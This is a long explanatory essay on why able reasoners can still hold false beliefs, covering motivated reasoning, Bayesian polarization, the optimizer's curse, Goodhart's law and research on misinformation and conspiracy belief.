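# Why high cognitive ability does not guarantee correct beliefs

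## What reasoning ability is, and three ways it can lead to false beliefs

Cognitive ability is the general skill at learning, reasoning and solving problems that intelligence tests measure. On average, people with more of it hold accurate beliefs more often. Yet a very able person can reason correctly and still reach a false belief. Suppose a woman believes that her local pharmacy opens every Sunday, but it stopped doing so last month. Today is Sunday, so she concludes that the pharmacy is open. Her deduction is valid, but it starts from a false belief about the opening hours, and a more able person with the same belief would have reached the same conclusion.

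### What intelligence tests measure

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), signed by 52 researchers, defines intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Gottfredson had invited 131 academics to sign, and four of those who declined rejected the whole idea of general intelligence. The signatories said that intelligence tests do not measure traits such as creativity, character and personality.

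The case for a single general ability goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Most tests today are based on a layered model, with general ability at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises this model.

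Fluid reasoning is one of the broad abilities, and people use it on new problems, where stored knowledge gives little help. A typical test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each item shows a geometric pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker must work out the pattern's rule to pick the piece that fits. Psychologists call accumulated knowledge "crystallized" intelligence and treat it as a separate broad ability. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024), fluid reasoning grows until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while knowledge can keep growing well into adulthood.

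Having an ability is also different from being inclined to use it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich illustrated this in *Rational and Irrational Thought* (Scientific American, 2009) with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80 percent of people answer that they cannot tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases when told they need to, but few do it unprompted, and people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to.

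Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, draw the same distinction between capacities and dispositions. They focus mainly on the willingness to consider other opinions, take contrary evidence seriously and put off making up one's mind, which they measure with a questionnaire. Higher scores on one version were correlated with better performance on all 20 parts of a battery of rational thinking tasks. On 17 of those parts, the questionnaire predicted some of the variation in performance that cognitive ability did not.

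However, high scorers are no less prone to myside bias, the habit of finding, judging or testing evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion. One possible reason is that it is easy to agree that people should revise their beliefs when thinking of a belief one would not mind losing.

Enjoying hard thinking is another separate trait. In a meta-analysis by Schweitzer and colleagues, which pooled results from about 25,000 people on this point, measures of that enjoyment correlated with fluid reasoning at only 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who greatly enjoys hard thinking can still spend all of it defending what she already believes.

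### Valid arguments and true beliefs

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The woman's argument about the pharmacy was valid but unsound.

People easily mistake an argument with a believable conclusion for a valid one. Popular Science's *Why the smartest people can make the dumbest mistakes*, an excerpt from a 2019 book by the journalist David Robson, gives this example: all living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things. Around 70 percent of university students accept this argument as valid. It is invalid because the first premise does not rule out things that need water but are not alive. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with an obviously false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen,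 therefore mice are insects.

An argument's validity alone does not determine whether its conclusion is true. Fluid reasoning helps a person see whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it does not give her the facts she needs to check those premises, such as a pharmacy's opening hours.

A belief is accurate if the world is the way the belief represents it. Stanovich and Toplak's definition of epistemic rationality requires beliefs to be true. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, require only that beliefs fit the available evidence. If the woman had checked the pharmacy's website the night before, and the owner had forgotten to update it, her belief would have met the looser standard but not the stricter one. The stricter standard is the relevant one for whether ability leads people to the truth, although it oddly counts bad luck as a failure of rationality.

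A person is instrumentally rational to the extent that she chooses the best means to her goals. She can do this and still hold false beliefs. A salesman who sincerely overrates his product may sell more of it, and as long as he does, wanting to sell gives him no reason to find out that he is wrong.

### Three routes to error

The simplest way that reasoning can lead to a false belief is by starting from a false premise. A doctor might, for example, come to believe that a useless treatment works. In a problem from the Scientific American article, 200 of 275 treated patients improved, or about 73 percent. If the doctor assumes that a treatment works whenever most of the patients who receive it get better, she can validly conclude that this one works. But 50 of 65 untreated patients also improved, or about 77 percent, so the figures give no sign of a benefit. Her error was the assumption, which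 is so ordinary that she may never have put it into words. Stanovich attributes such mistakes to gaps in what people have learned about probability and scientific method, and he points out that an intelligent person can finish school without learning either.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. For example, a doctor who invented a treatment might find reasons to discount the figures for untreated patients. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. The bias enters earlier, when they search for evidence. A student who wants to think she will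 do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, and sincerely believe that she has reviewed the evidence.

Psychologists were already debating this idea in the 1970s. Critics argued that people may draw a flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs make it plausible, even if they have no wish to believe it, and that this would explain the experiments just as well. Kunda replied by describing how a wish could influence what people remember and which reasoning strategies they choose. The criticism still matters because a false premise and a desire to reach a particular conclusion can produce the same behaviour.

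A mis-specified objective is a goal or reward that stands in for what someone wants but that people can meet without achieving it. Suppose a hospital pays the doctor's clinic according to the share of treated patients who improve. She can raise that share by choosing patients who would have recovered anyway, and the better she reasons, the faster she can raise it. She can do this without any mistaken assumption about medicine or any wish to believe in the treatment. But anyone who takes the higher share as proof that the treatment works forms a false belief. The hospital's managers probably will, and after a few good years perhaps the doctor will too.

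These situations look alike from outside because in each one somebody confidently reports that the treatment works, but the errors need different corrections. The doctor who never thought about untreated patients needs to see their figures and hear why they matter. The inventor has already seen them, and further evidence may only give her more to explain away. Reading the evidence with a different goal might help her.

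Kunda describes experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people that they would have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, these people relied less on the evidence they saw first, but only if he warned them before they saw any evidence. But in a later experiment, Tetlock and a colleague found that people who expected to justify themselves thought harder and did worse, because they let irrelevant details dilute their predictions. Wanting to be accurate helps a person who has a better method available. For the inventor, giving the figures to someone with no stake in the treatment seems safer.

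Neither remedy helps much when a clinic's funding depends on its recovery rate. The hospital has to change what it pays for, for instance by basing funding on the difference in recovery rates between treated patients and similar untreated ones.

Real cases are harder to classify. In 1922 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, invited the illusionist Harry Houdini to a séance, where Conan Doyle's wife filled some twenty pages with messages supposedly from Houdini's dead mother. Houdini noticed that the messages were in fluent English and written as if by a Christian, though his mother was Jewish and had never learned English. Conan Doyle remained a believer. Robson, who tells the story in the Popular Science excerpt, attributes this to motivated reasoning, since spiritualism was a great comfort to Conan Doyle. That may well be right, but Conan Doyle also started from the premise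 that the dead can speak through mediums, and a person who accepts that premise can accept a few oddities in the messages. We can't tell from the anecdote whether the comfort or the premise kept him believing.

### Dysrationalia

*Dysrationalia* (Stanovich, 1993) proposed a new learning disability by that name, the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. Stanovich modeled it on dyslexia. Specialists commonly defined learning disabilities by a gap between a person's intelligence and a particular skill, such as reading, and he saw no reason to think the list of such gaps was complete. He intended the proposal, which he called a "demonstration proof", partly as a provocation to make his colleagues think harder about the role of intelligence in their definitions.

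Robert Sternberg, a theorist of intelligence, objected that Stanovich had offered no theory of why some people are dysrational or how they become so, and no way to measure the condition. Sternberg also feared that psychologists would apply the label to anyone whose beliefs they did not share.

Part of the quarrel was about a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a club that admits people solely on their IQ scores. In the survey, 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms and 56 percent in visitors from other planets. Sternberg answered that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false. Stanovich replied that, whatever the beliefs were, he was questioning how people had arrived at them and whether they had weighed the evidence properly. That principle seems right, but the percentages are poor support for it because they don't show how anyone arrived at these beliefs.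 Without matching figures for other Canadians, they also don't show whether a high IQ made such beliefs more or less common.

Stanovich later supplied much of what Sternberg had found missing. He traced dysrationalia to two causes: a tendency to settle for the thinking that takes the least effort, and gaps in the knowledge that good reasoning needs. By 2016, he and his colleagues had developed a full test of rational thinking. The two causes fit the Levesque puzzle and the untreated patients well, but they fit Conan Doyle less well, since he seems to have put a great deal of effort into defending his belief.

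The size of the mismatch depends on the measure. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and many tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35, while Robson reports about 0.47 between university entrance scores and one batch of the later test. Stanovich sometimes claimed more than such correlations support. In the Scientific American article, he wrote that people with high IQs are no less likely to take the mental short cut, but a few paragraphs later he gave a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 between IQ and avoiding it, which is a modest advantage for more intelligent people.

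### Two claims to keep apart

Discussions of clever people's mistakes often confuse two claims that need different evidence. The first is that high ability does not guarantee correct beliefs. It is established if the correlation between ability and correct beliefs is well below 1, and it can be true even if ability helps on every subject. The second is that ability makes some errors worse, so that on certain questions people with more ability end up further from the truth, or more biased, than people with less.

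Kunda's account is a reason to take the stronger claim seriously. If people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, someone who is good at justifying beliefs might be able to believe more of what she wants. But the same skill might let her notice that her case is weak, so the account alone is not enough to show whether the claim is true.

Robson treats the stronger claim as more or less established. In his main example, climate change, more educated Democrats are more likely to accept the scientific evidence that human carbon emissions are warming the planet, while more educated Republicans are less likely to. But education is not the same as cognitive ability, and educated partisans may also have read more of what their own side writes, and so start from different premises. Researchers have used experiments on numeracy and politics to try to separate these explanations,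 but they dispute the results. To support the stronger claim, the experiments would have to show that ability increases error among people who begin with the same beliefs and see the same evidence.

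## Formal arguments: what correct reasoning cannot repair

We can use logic and probability theory to work out, without experiments, which false beliefs a person could still hold if she never made a mistake in reasoning. Greater ability could not rule out those errors for anyone else either.

### Uncertain premises

Most arguments start from premises that are probable rather than certain. Edgington (1995) begins *The Logic of Uncertainty* by asking what someone should think about an argument's conclusion if she sees that the argument is valid and thinks, but isn't sure, that its premises are true.

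The probability that all of an argument's premises are true is never higher than the probability of the least probable one, and it is usually much lower. Suppose an argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, and they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. To be 90 percent sure that all ten are true, someone would have to be about 99 percent sure of each.

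The answer changes if the premises are connected. If she took all ten from one textbook that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9, the same as for each premise alone. Suppose instead that a lottery has ten tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, the premise "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten tickets lose is zero. Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the lottery paradox.

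A rule associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams covers all these cases: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Adams and Levine (1975) define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.2, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8. With ten such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the rule no longer guarantees the conclusion a probability above 0. The lottery shows that this worst case can happen.

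The rule is too pessimistic when an argument contains premises it doesn't need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an example in symbols. In a concrete version, a detective concludes that a hotel register is genuine and that at least one of two witnesses is right. Her uncertainty is 1/11 about the register and 2/11 about each witness. She also believes, with an uncertainty of 4/11, that the suspect had a motive, but her conclusion doesn't depend on this. Adding all four uncertainties limits the conclusion's uncertainty to 9/11, and leaving out the motive lowers the limit to 5/11. A refined version of the rule counts each witness at half weight, because only one of them needs to be right, and this lowers the limit to 3/11. The second witness makes the conclusion safer, which the detective could not have achieved by thinking harder about the first.

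Ability does help with a long argument. Suppose the probability that all ten independent premises are true is 0.35, and a weaker reasoner has a one in five chance of making a mistake between the premises and the conclusion. The probability that her premises are all true and her reasoning is valid is then about 0.28. For a perfect reasoner, who makes no mistakes, it is 0.35, and she can raise it only by finding out more about the premises. She may even do worse if she uses her skill to build longer arguments, since each extra uncertain premise lowers the joint probability. A single bad premise can ruin an expert's argument, as it did Lord Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth.

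A conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. The woman who was wrong about her pharmacy's Sunday hours might still find it open because the owner had come in to give flu vaccinations. So 0.35 is the lowest probability that the conclusion of the ten-premise argument can have. If the conclusion would be true half the time even when some premise fails, its probability is 0.35 plus half of 0.65, or about 0.67. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the premises and treat the product as the probability of the conclusion leave out the cases where the conclusion is true despite a false premise.

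### Two perfect reasoners and one report

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a claim before seeing new evidence. To revise it by Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises her confidence, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Suppose Ann and Ben both give a new drug a 0.5 probability of working, and a newspaper reports that it works. Ann thinks the newspaper is right about drugs 80 percent of the time. Ben thinks it is right only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because he believes makers of useless drugs pay for its coverage. Ann's likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so her odds go from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Ben's ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25, so his probability falls to 0.2. Both applied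 Bayes' rule correctly, but they now disagree about a drug they agreed on before reading the report.

Psychologists have often treated this kind of split as a sign of irrationality. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) quotes two psychologists who wrote in 1982 that it went against any defensible strategy they could imagine for using evidence. The paper responds with an example in which Alice and Bob look at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

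Two people can move apart like this only if one has a likelihood ratio above 1 and the other has a ratio below 1. Jern and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true and both people agree on how it depends on that. It can happen when something else also affects the evidence, such as who is playing white or who is paying the newspaper, and the two people disagree about that.

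Jern and colleagues then reconsider a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Suppose a supporter gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the death penalty deters crime, but believes that most experts disagree with her and that researchers' expectations can distort their results. If she is right and the experts are wrong, studies should come out both ways, as these two do. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues assign, she should move from 0.8 to about 0.88, and an opponent with the opposite opinions should move from 0.2 to about 0.12. They claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that the participants reasoned this way.

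They also ran an experiment that controlled participants' assumptions. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, then gave them two contradictory test results for a patient. For some participants, the chart made one result much less believable than the other, so the right response was to discount it and grow more confident in the first diagnosis. When the question pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 percent of these people grew more confident, against 22 percent of a comparison group whose test results gave no reason for more confidence. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. Background beliefs did change how people read the evidence, but many participants didn't follow Bayes' rule.

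More evidence brings people's opinions together only under certain conditions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the standard theorem on this in 1962, and *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, sets it out in detail. Ann and Ben must see the same growing stream of evidence, and that stream must eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Ben must also not rule out anything Ann considers possible. Ann can then be sure, with probability 1, that their opinions will converge. For Ben to be sure of it too, Ann must not rule out anything he considers possible. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes these two conditions together as agreement on what events are possible.

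When people do start with open minds, agreement can come quite fast. In a simulation from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, one observer starts out expecting a coin to land heads 11 percent of the time and another expects 89 percent. The true figure is 65 percent. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a different theorem explains this example, because the simulation fixes the coin's bias in advance.)

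Ann and Ben's newspaper fails one of the conditions. Suppose it prints 100 independent reports about the drug and 80 are favourable. If they keep their opinions of the newspaper, Ann becomes practically certain that the drug works and Ben that it doesn't. Yet both expect about 80 percent of future reports to be favourable, so no further report will surprise one of them more than the other. Reading more reports will therefore never show them who is right, though a trial of the drug might do so in a few months.

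A prior of zero is worse, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. No evidence can change the mind of a person who starts there, or of one who starts at 1. By contrast, six independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, raise a prior of one in a million to about even odds, and six more raise it to about a million to one in favour.

Such certainties can also lead people to opposite and irreversible conclusions on a related question, even when neither began with an extreme opinion about it. In an example adapted from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives a rumour a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and asks how likely it is that the rumour and the coin "match", meaning that the rumour is true and the coin landed heads, or the rumour is false and it landed tails. Both say 0.5. When they learn that the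 coin landed heads, the first moves to 0.1 and the second to 0.9. Had they been certain about the rumour, one at 0 and the other at 1, they would have moved from 0.5 to 0 and 1, and no evidence could have brought them back.

Nielsen and Stewart point out that when there are enough possibilities, even a rational person has to give some of them a probability of zero. For example, someone who is unsure how long a boxing match will last, measured with perfect precision, has to give most exact durations a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the theorem's condition is a substantial assumption about how much two people already agree, and that rationality alone does not require it.

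### Selected arguments

Ann and Ben took the evidence as it came, but people usually search for it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that wishes affect beliefs mainly through this search. A simple calculation shows what might happen when the person searching is more skilled.

Suppose a woman wants to believe a claim, and every independent argument she finds has a likelihood ratio of 2, either for the claim or against it. She finds equal numbers on both sides, so a fair reading would leave her at even odds. But she dismisses half of the opposing arguments because she has found a flaw in each. If she finds four on each side, she counts four in favour and two against, and the surplus of two gives her odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If she is a better researcher and finds ten on each side, she counts ten in favour and five against, and her odds are 32 to 1.

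| Arguments found on each side | Share of opposing arguments she dismisses | Her odds | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | half | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | half | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | eight in ten | 256 to 1 | over 99% |
| 10 | one in ten | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Over many questions with evenly balanced evidence, the answer she wants will be true about half the time. With ten arguments on each side, she is much more confident than with four but right no more often, so her calibration (the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right) is worse.

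This result depends on her skill not making her fairer. In the last row of the table, the more skilled person dismisses only one opposing argument in ten, and she ends up closer to even odds than the less skilled person, who found four a side and dismissed half. The result also depends on the evidence being balanced. Suppose she finds four arguments in favour and twelve against. She dismisses six, and the remaining six outweigh her four, so she gives the belief odds of 1 to 4. With more skill she might find ten and thirty, and her odds would be 1 to 32, so skill takes her further in the right direction despite her bias. When she dismisses half, skill takes her further in the wrong direction only if the opposing arguments outnumber the favourable ones by less than two to one. That fits Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion they want when they can't build a decent case for it.

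Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, asks how to reason when someone else selects the arguments. A clever arguer wants to sell a box that might contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can leave out facts he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer raises her estimate after every such statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make her believe anything.

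She can avoid this by asking how likely he was to say what he said, given how he chooses what to mention. Suppose she knows that there are ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for or against a diamond, and that he will mention every favourable one. He mentions three. If she counts only those three, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a diamond. But she can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, and all ten together give odds of 1 to 16, so his true statements are good evidence against a diamond once she knows how he selected them.

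A person can do the same thing to herself. In *The Bottom Line*, another of his posts, Yudkowsky compares the arguer with a curious inquirer who examines all the signs before writing down a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, while the arguer's depends on which owner paid more, whatever arguments he adds afterwards. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about one's own thinking, since "my opponent is only a clever arguer" is also an easy way to dismiss arguments. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, also from 2007, he gives a similar warning about learning the names of fallacies. Someone who looks for fallacies only in arguments she dislikes will find more reasons to dismiss them, which would move her from the second row of the table to the third.

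The contrast between the inquirer and the arguer is slightly overstated, because true claims are usually easier to argue for. Suppose an ordinary advocate can make a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. A convincing case from him is then some evidence that the claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If a brilliant advocate can make one for 99 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, the ratio is only 1.1. So when people argue for conclusions they have already chosen, an audience learns less from being convinced by a more skilled arguer, and would do better to check the claim directly.

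### The best-looking option

A person can also be misled when she chooses among options without favouring any in advance. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, she is more likely to pick an option whose value she has overestimated. On average, the option she picks is therefore worth less than she estimated.

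In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. An analyst who diligently thinks of a hundred options instead of ten gains nothing in this example, and her estimate for the option that looks best is, on average, further from the truth.

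The excess is smaller when the options really differ, because a much better option can win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's original numbers for this case were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, but the corrected figures they published in 2007 show the same pattern.

They recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in the estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The right adjustment is then to halve every estimate. The best-looking of a hundred options will have an estimate of about 3.5 on average and a true value of about 1.8. Searching through a hundred options was still worthwhile, since an option picked at random would be worth zero on average, but the analyst would be wrong to believe the 3.5. To avoid that mistake, she needs to know roughly how large her errors are and how much the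 true values vary, which she can't learn from the winning estimate.

The same reasoning applies to explanations. A scientist who tries many theories on one set of data and keeps the one that fits best should expect that theory to fit the next set less well. The expected drop in fit grows with the number of theories she tried.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. The hospital that pays clinics by the share of treated patients who recover can illustrate all four.

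Regressional failure is close to the optimizer's curse. If the hospital rewards the clinic with the best recovery rate, it will partly be rewarding good luck, and the rate will probably fall the next year even if nobody has done anything wrong. Extremal failure occurs when a measure works over the usual range but not at its far end. Among clinics with recovery rates between 60 and 80 percent, a higher rate may well mean better doctors, but a clinic that reports 100 percent is probably treating people who were hardly ill.

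Causal failure comes from confusing a sign of success with a cause of it. Patients who attend follow-up appointments may be healthier because ill patients find it hard to travel. If the hospital notices the pattern and pays for taxis, attendance will rise, but the patients may be no healthier. Adversarial failure requires a second person with her own goal, such as the doctor who raises her recovery rate by choosing patients who would have recovered anyway.

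Ability reduces some of these failures and worsens others. A manager who understands statistics can allow for luck, and one who thinks carefully about causes may not pay for the taxis. But the doctor's ability works against the hospital when she games the measure, and the more options she can think of, the sooner she will reach the extreme cases where the measure fails. Examinations that give no credit for admitting ignorance create the same problem on a small scale by rewarding guessing.

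### Reasons not to care about the truth

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that people may hold false beliefs without being paid to, because being wrong does them no harm. He calls this "rational irrationality" and applies it to elections in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Suppose a policy would cost a voter $10,000, and his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes. Supporting it by mistake has an expected cost to him of a tenth of a cent. If believing in the policy makes him feel loyal or generous, that feeling is easily worth more to him.

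Caplan argues that when mistakes do such people little harm, they relax their standards and stop looking for evidence that might change their minds. He doesn't think they knowingly choose to believe falsehoods. If voters were merely uninformed, they might err in different directions and their errors might cancel out, but if they believe what feels good, many of them will make the same error. A more able voter could discover the truth with less effort, which ought to help a little, but his ability would not increase the tenth of a cent he would save.

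The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky offer another explanation, that people vote to express their values, much as they might cheer for a team. A voter could do that without false beliefs about what a policy will do. So election results alone are poor evidence for Caplan's view. Better evidence would come from asking people to bet real money on a policy's consequences and seeing whether their answers changed.

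The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If so, becoming more intelligent would not by itself make anyone care more about the truth. One objection is that some moral truths may motivate anyone who understands them, in which case a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover better goals. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and that an agent might have all of these skills and remain unmoved by morality. The thesis probably matters less for human beliefs than it first appears to, because true beliefs are useful for most goals. A person who wants only to be rich, for example, still needs to know which investments will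 make money.

### How often these conditions hold

Calculation can prove that high ability doesn't guarantee correct beliefs, because a single example of a perfect reasoner who reaches a false belief, such as Ann or Ben, is enough. The stronger claim, that ability makes some errors worse, depends on facts about people that the calculations assume, so calculation can't settle it.

To gauge how common justified polarization might be, Jern and colleagues ran simulations that each generated 20,000 random versions of situations in which something besides the truth of a claim affects the evidence. Two perfect reasoners moved apart in 4.8 to 11.7 percent of them, depending on the setup, which shows that the effect doesn't need carefully chosen numbers. But everyday disagreements are not randomly generated, and Jern and colleagues say that finding the real frequency would take a large collection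 of everyday problems.

The selected-arguments calculation needs a different kind of data, because nobody can deduce what share of opposing arguments people dismiss, or whether that share rises or falls with ability. If able people find more arguments but dismiss a much smaller share of the ones they dislike, they will end up nearer the truth. The stronger claim will then be false, even though their finding more arguments seems to support it.

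## Surveys and tests: how far ability predicts accurate belief

To find out how often able people hold accurate beliefs, psychologists test people's cognitive ability, then either ask them to judge claims whose truth is known or observe how they treat evidence about their own opinions. People who score higher judge most kinds of claim better, but they seem to be about as biased toward their own opinions as everyone else.

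### Telling true news from false

Many of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Researchers treat a high score as a sign of analytical thinking. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, warn that the test measures general ability as well as the habit of checking a first answer.

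Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether news headlines were true. People were right 68 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed.

Someone who doubts every headline will do well on false ones and badly on true ones. Sultan and colleagues therefore separated discrimination ability (how well a person tells true headlines from false ones) from response bias (a general tendency to call headlines true or to call them false). They cite an earlier analysis of an exercise that had seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation but had only made them more suspicious of all news.

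Of the personal traits in the main analysis, analytical thinking had the largest effect on discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People one standard deviation above average on the Cognitive Reflection Test scored an estimated 0.66 higher on discrimination than people one standard deviation below, on a scale where the average person scored 1.19. That difference corresponds to roughly ten percentage points of accuracy. The higher scorers were also slightly more inclined to call any headline false.

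Education had no credible effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The estimate was 0.07, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.13. More educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The analysis compared people with equal scores for analytical thinking, so if education improves analytical thinking, that benefit would have counted as an effect of analytical thinking, not education.

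Older people were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false ones (0.38), even though fluid reasoning declines with age. This may be because they have had longer to accumulate knowledge, although older people who volunteer for online studies may not be typical. People also did better when the headline's source was shown. Both results fit the view that judging a claim takes facts as well as reasoning.

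People were more inclined to call a headline true when it favoured their own party, whether or not it was true. The effect on response bias was 0.29, and there was no credible effect on discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The effect on bias was 0.16 larger for people one standard deviation above average in analytical thinking than for people one standard deviation below (about 0.37 versus 0.21).

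These estimates can be turned into a rough forecast of how often two otherwise average readers would believe four kinds of headline:

| Headline | More analytical reader | Less analytical reader |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours her party | 79% | 73% |
| True, favours the other party | 67% | 65% |
| False, favours her party | 24% | 40% |
| False, favours the other party | 14% | 32% |

More analytical readers' belief in a headline changes by 10 to 12 percentage points depending on which party it favours, compared with 7 or 8 points for less analytical readers. But the more analytical readers are more accurate in every row of the table, including the one for false stories that favour their own party. The result therefore gives some support to the claim that ability makes people more biased, but none to the claim that it makes their beliefs less accurate.

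Sultan and colleagues urge caution about the interaction because it is so small. Its size could explain why small studies missed it, but they can't explain why large ones did too. They suspect it is partly because researchers have used the same idea to cover numeracy, education and intelligence. The legal scholar Dan Kahan's experiment on numeracy and politics, and the attempts to repeat it, test the idea more directly.

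People's tendency to believe headlines that favour their own party may not come from loyalty at all. Those headlines may be more familiar to them, and in the six experiments that asked about familiarity, people were much more likely to believe headlines they recognised. A person who has read a lot of her own party's news may also have reasons to find its claims more probable. Even two perfect reasoners would disagree about headlines in much the same way if they started with different background beliefs.

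### Conspiracy theories

People who think more analytically are less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found a correlation of −0.19. If someone picked two people at random, the more reflective one would believe less in conspiracy theories about 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. The relationship is small but very consistent, with 94 percent of the estimates negative. Yelbuz and colleagues found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results. Questionnaires about thinking style gave similar correlations to problem-solving tests.

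A second meta-analysis from 2022, by Stasielowicz, also found that people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. In *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2024), Imhoff and Bertlich accept that these correlations are real but doubt that they have much to do with conspiracies. Nearly all the studies measure belief in theories that are probably false, so someone who agrees with them might be unusually suspicious of secret plots or might just agree easily with false statements.

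Some conspiracy theories are true. In the 1960s, American political activists suspected that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. They were right, and the proof came out after a group of citizens stole files from an FBI field office. If a questionnaire included only theories like this one, researchers might find that believers thought more carefully than sceptics.

Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff tried to separate the two explanations in experiments that Imhoff and Bertlich describe. They invented several conspiracy theories, asked one group of people how plausible each was, and asked a second group how far they believed them. People who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to believe the implausible theories, but scores were unrelated to belief in the plausible ones. Because the theories were fictional, nobody could be right or wrong about them.

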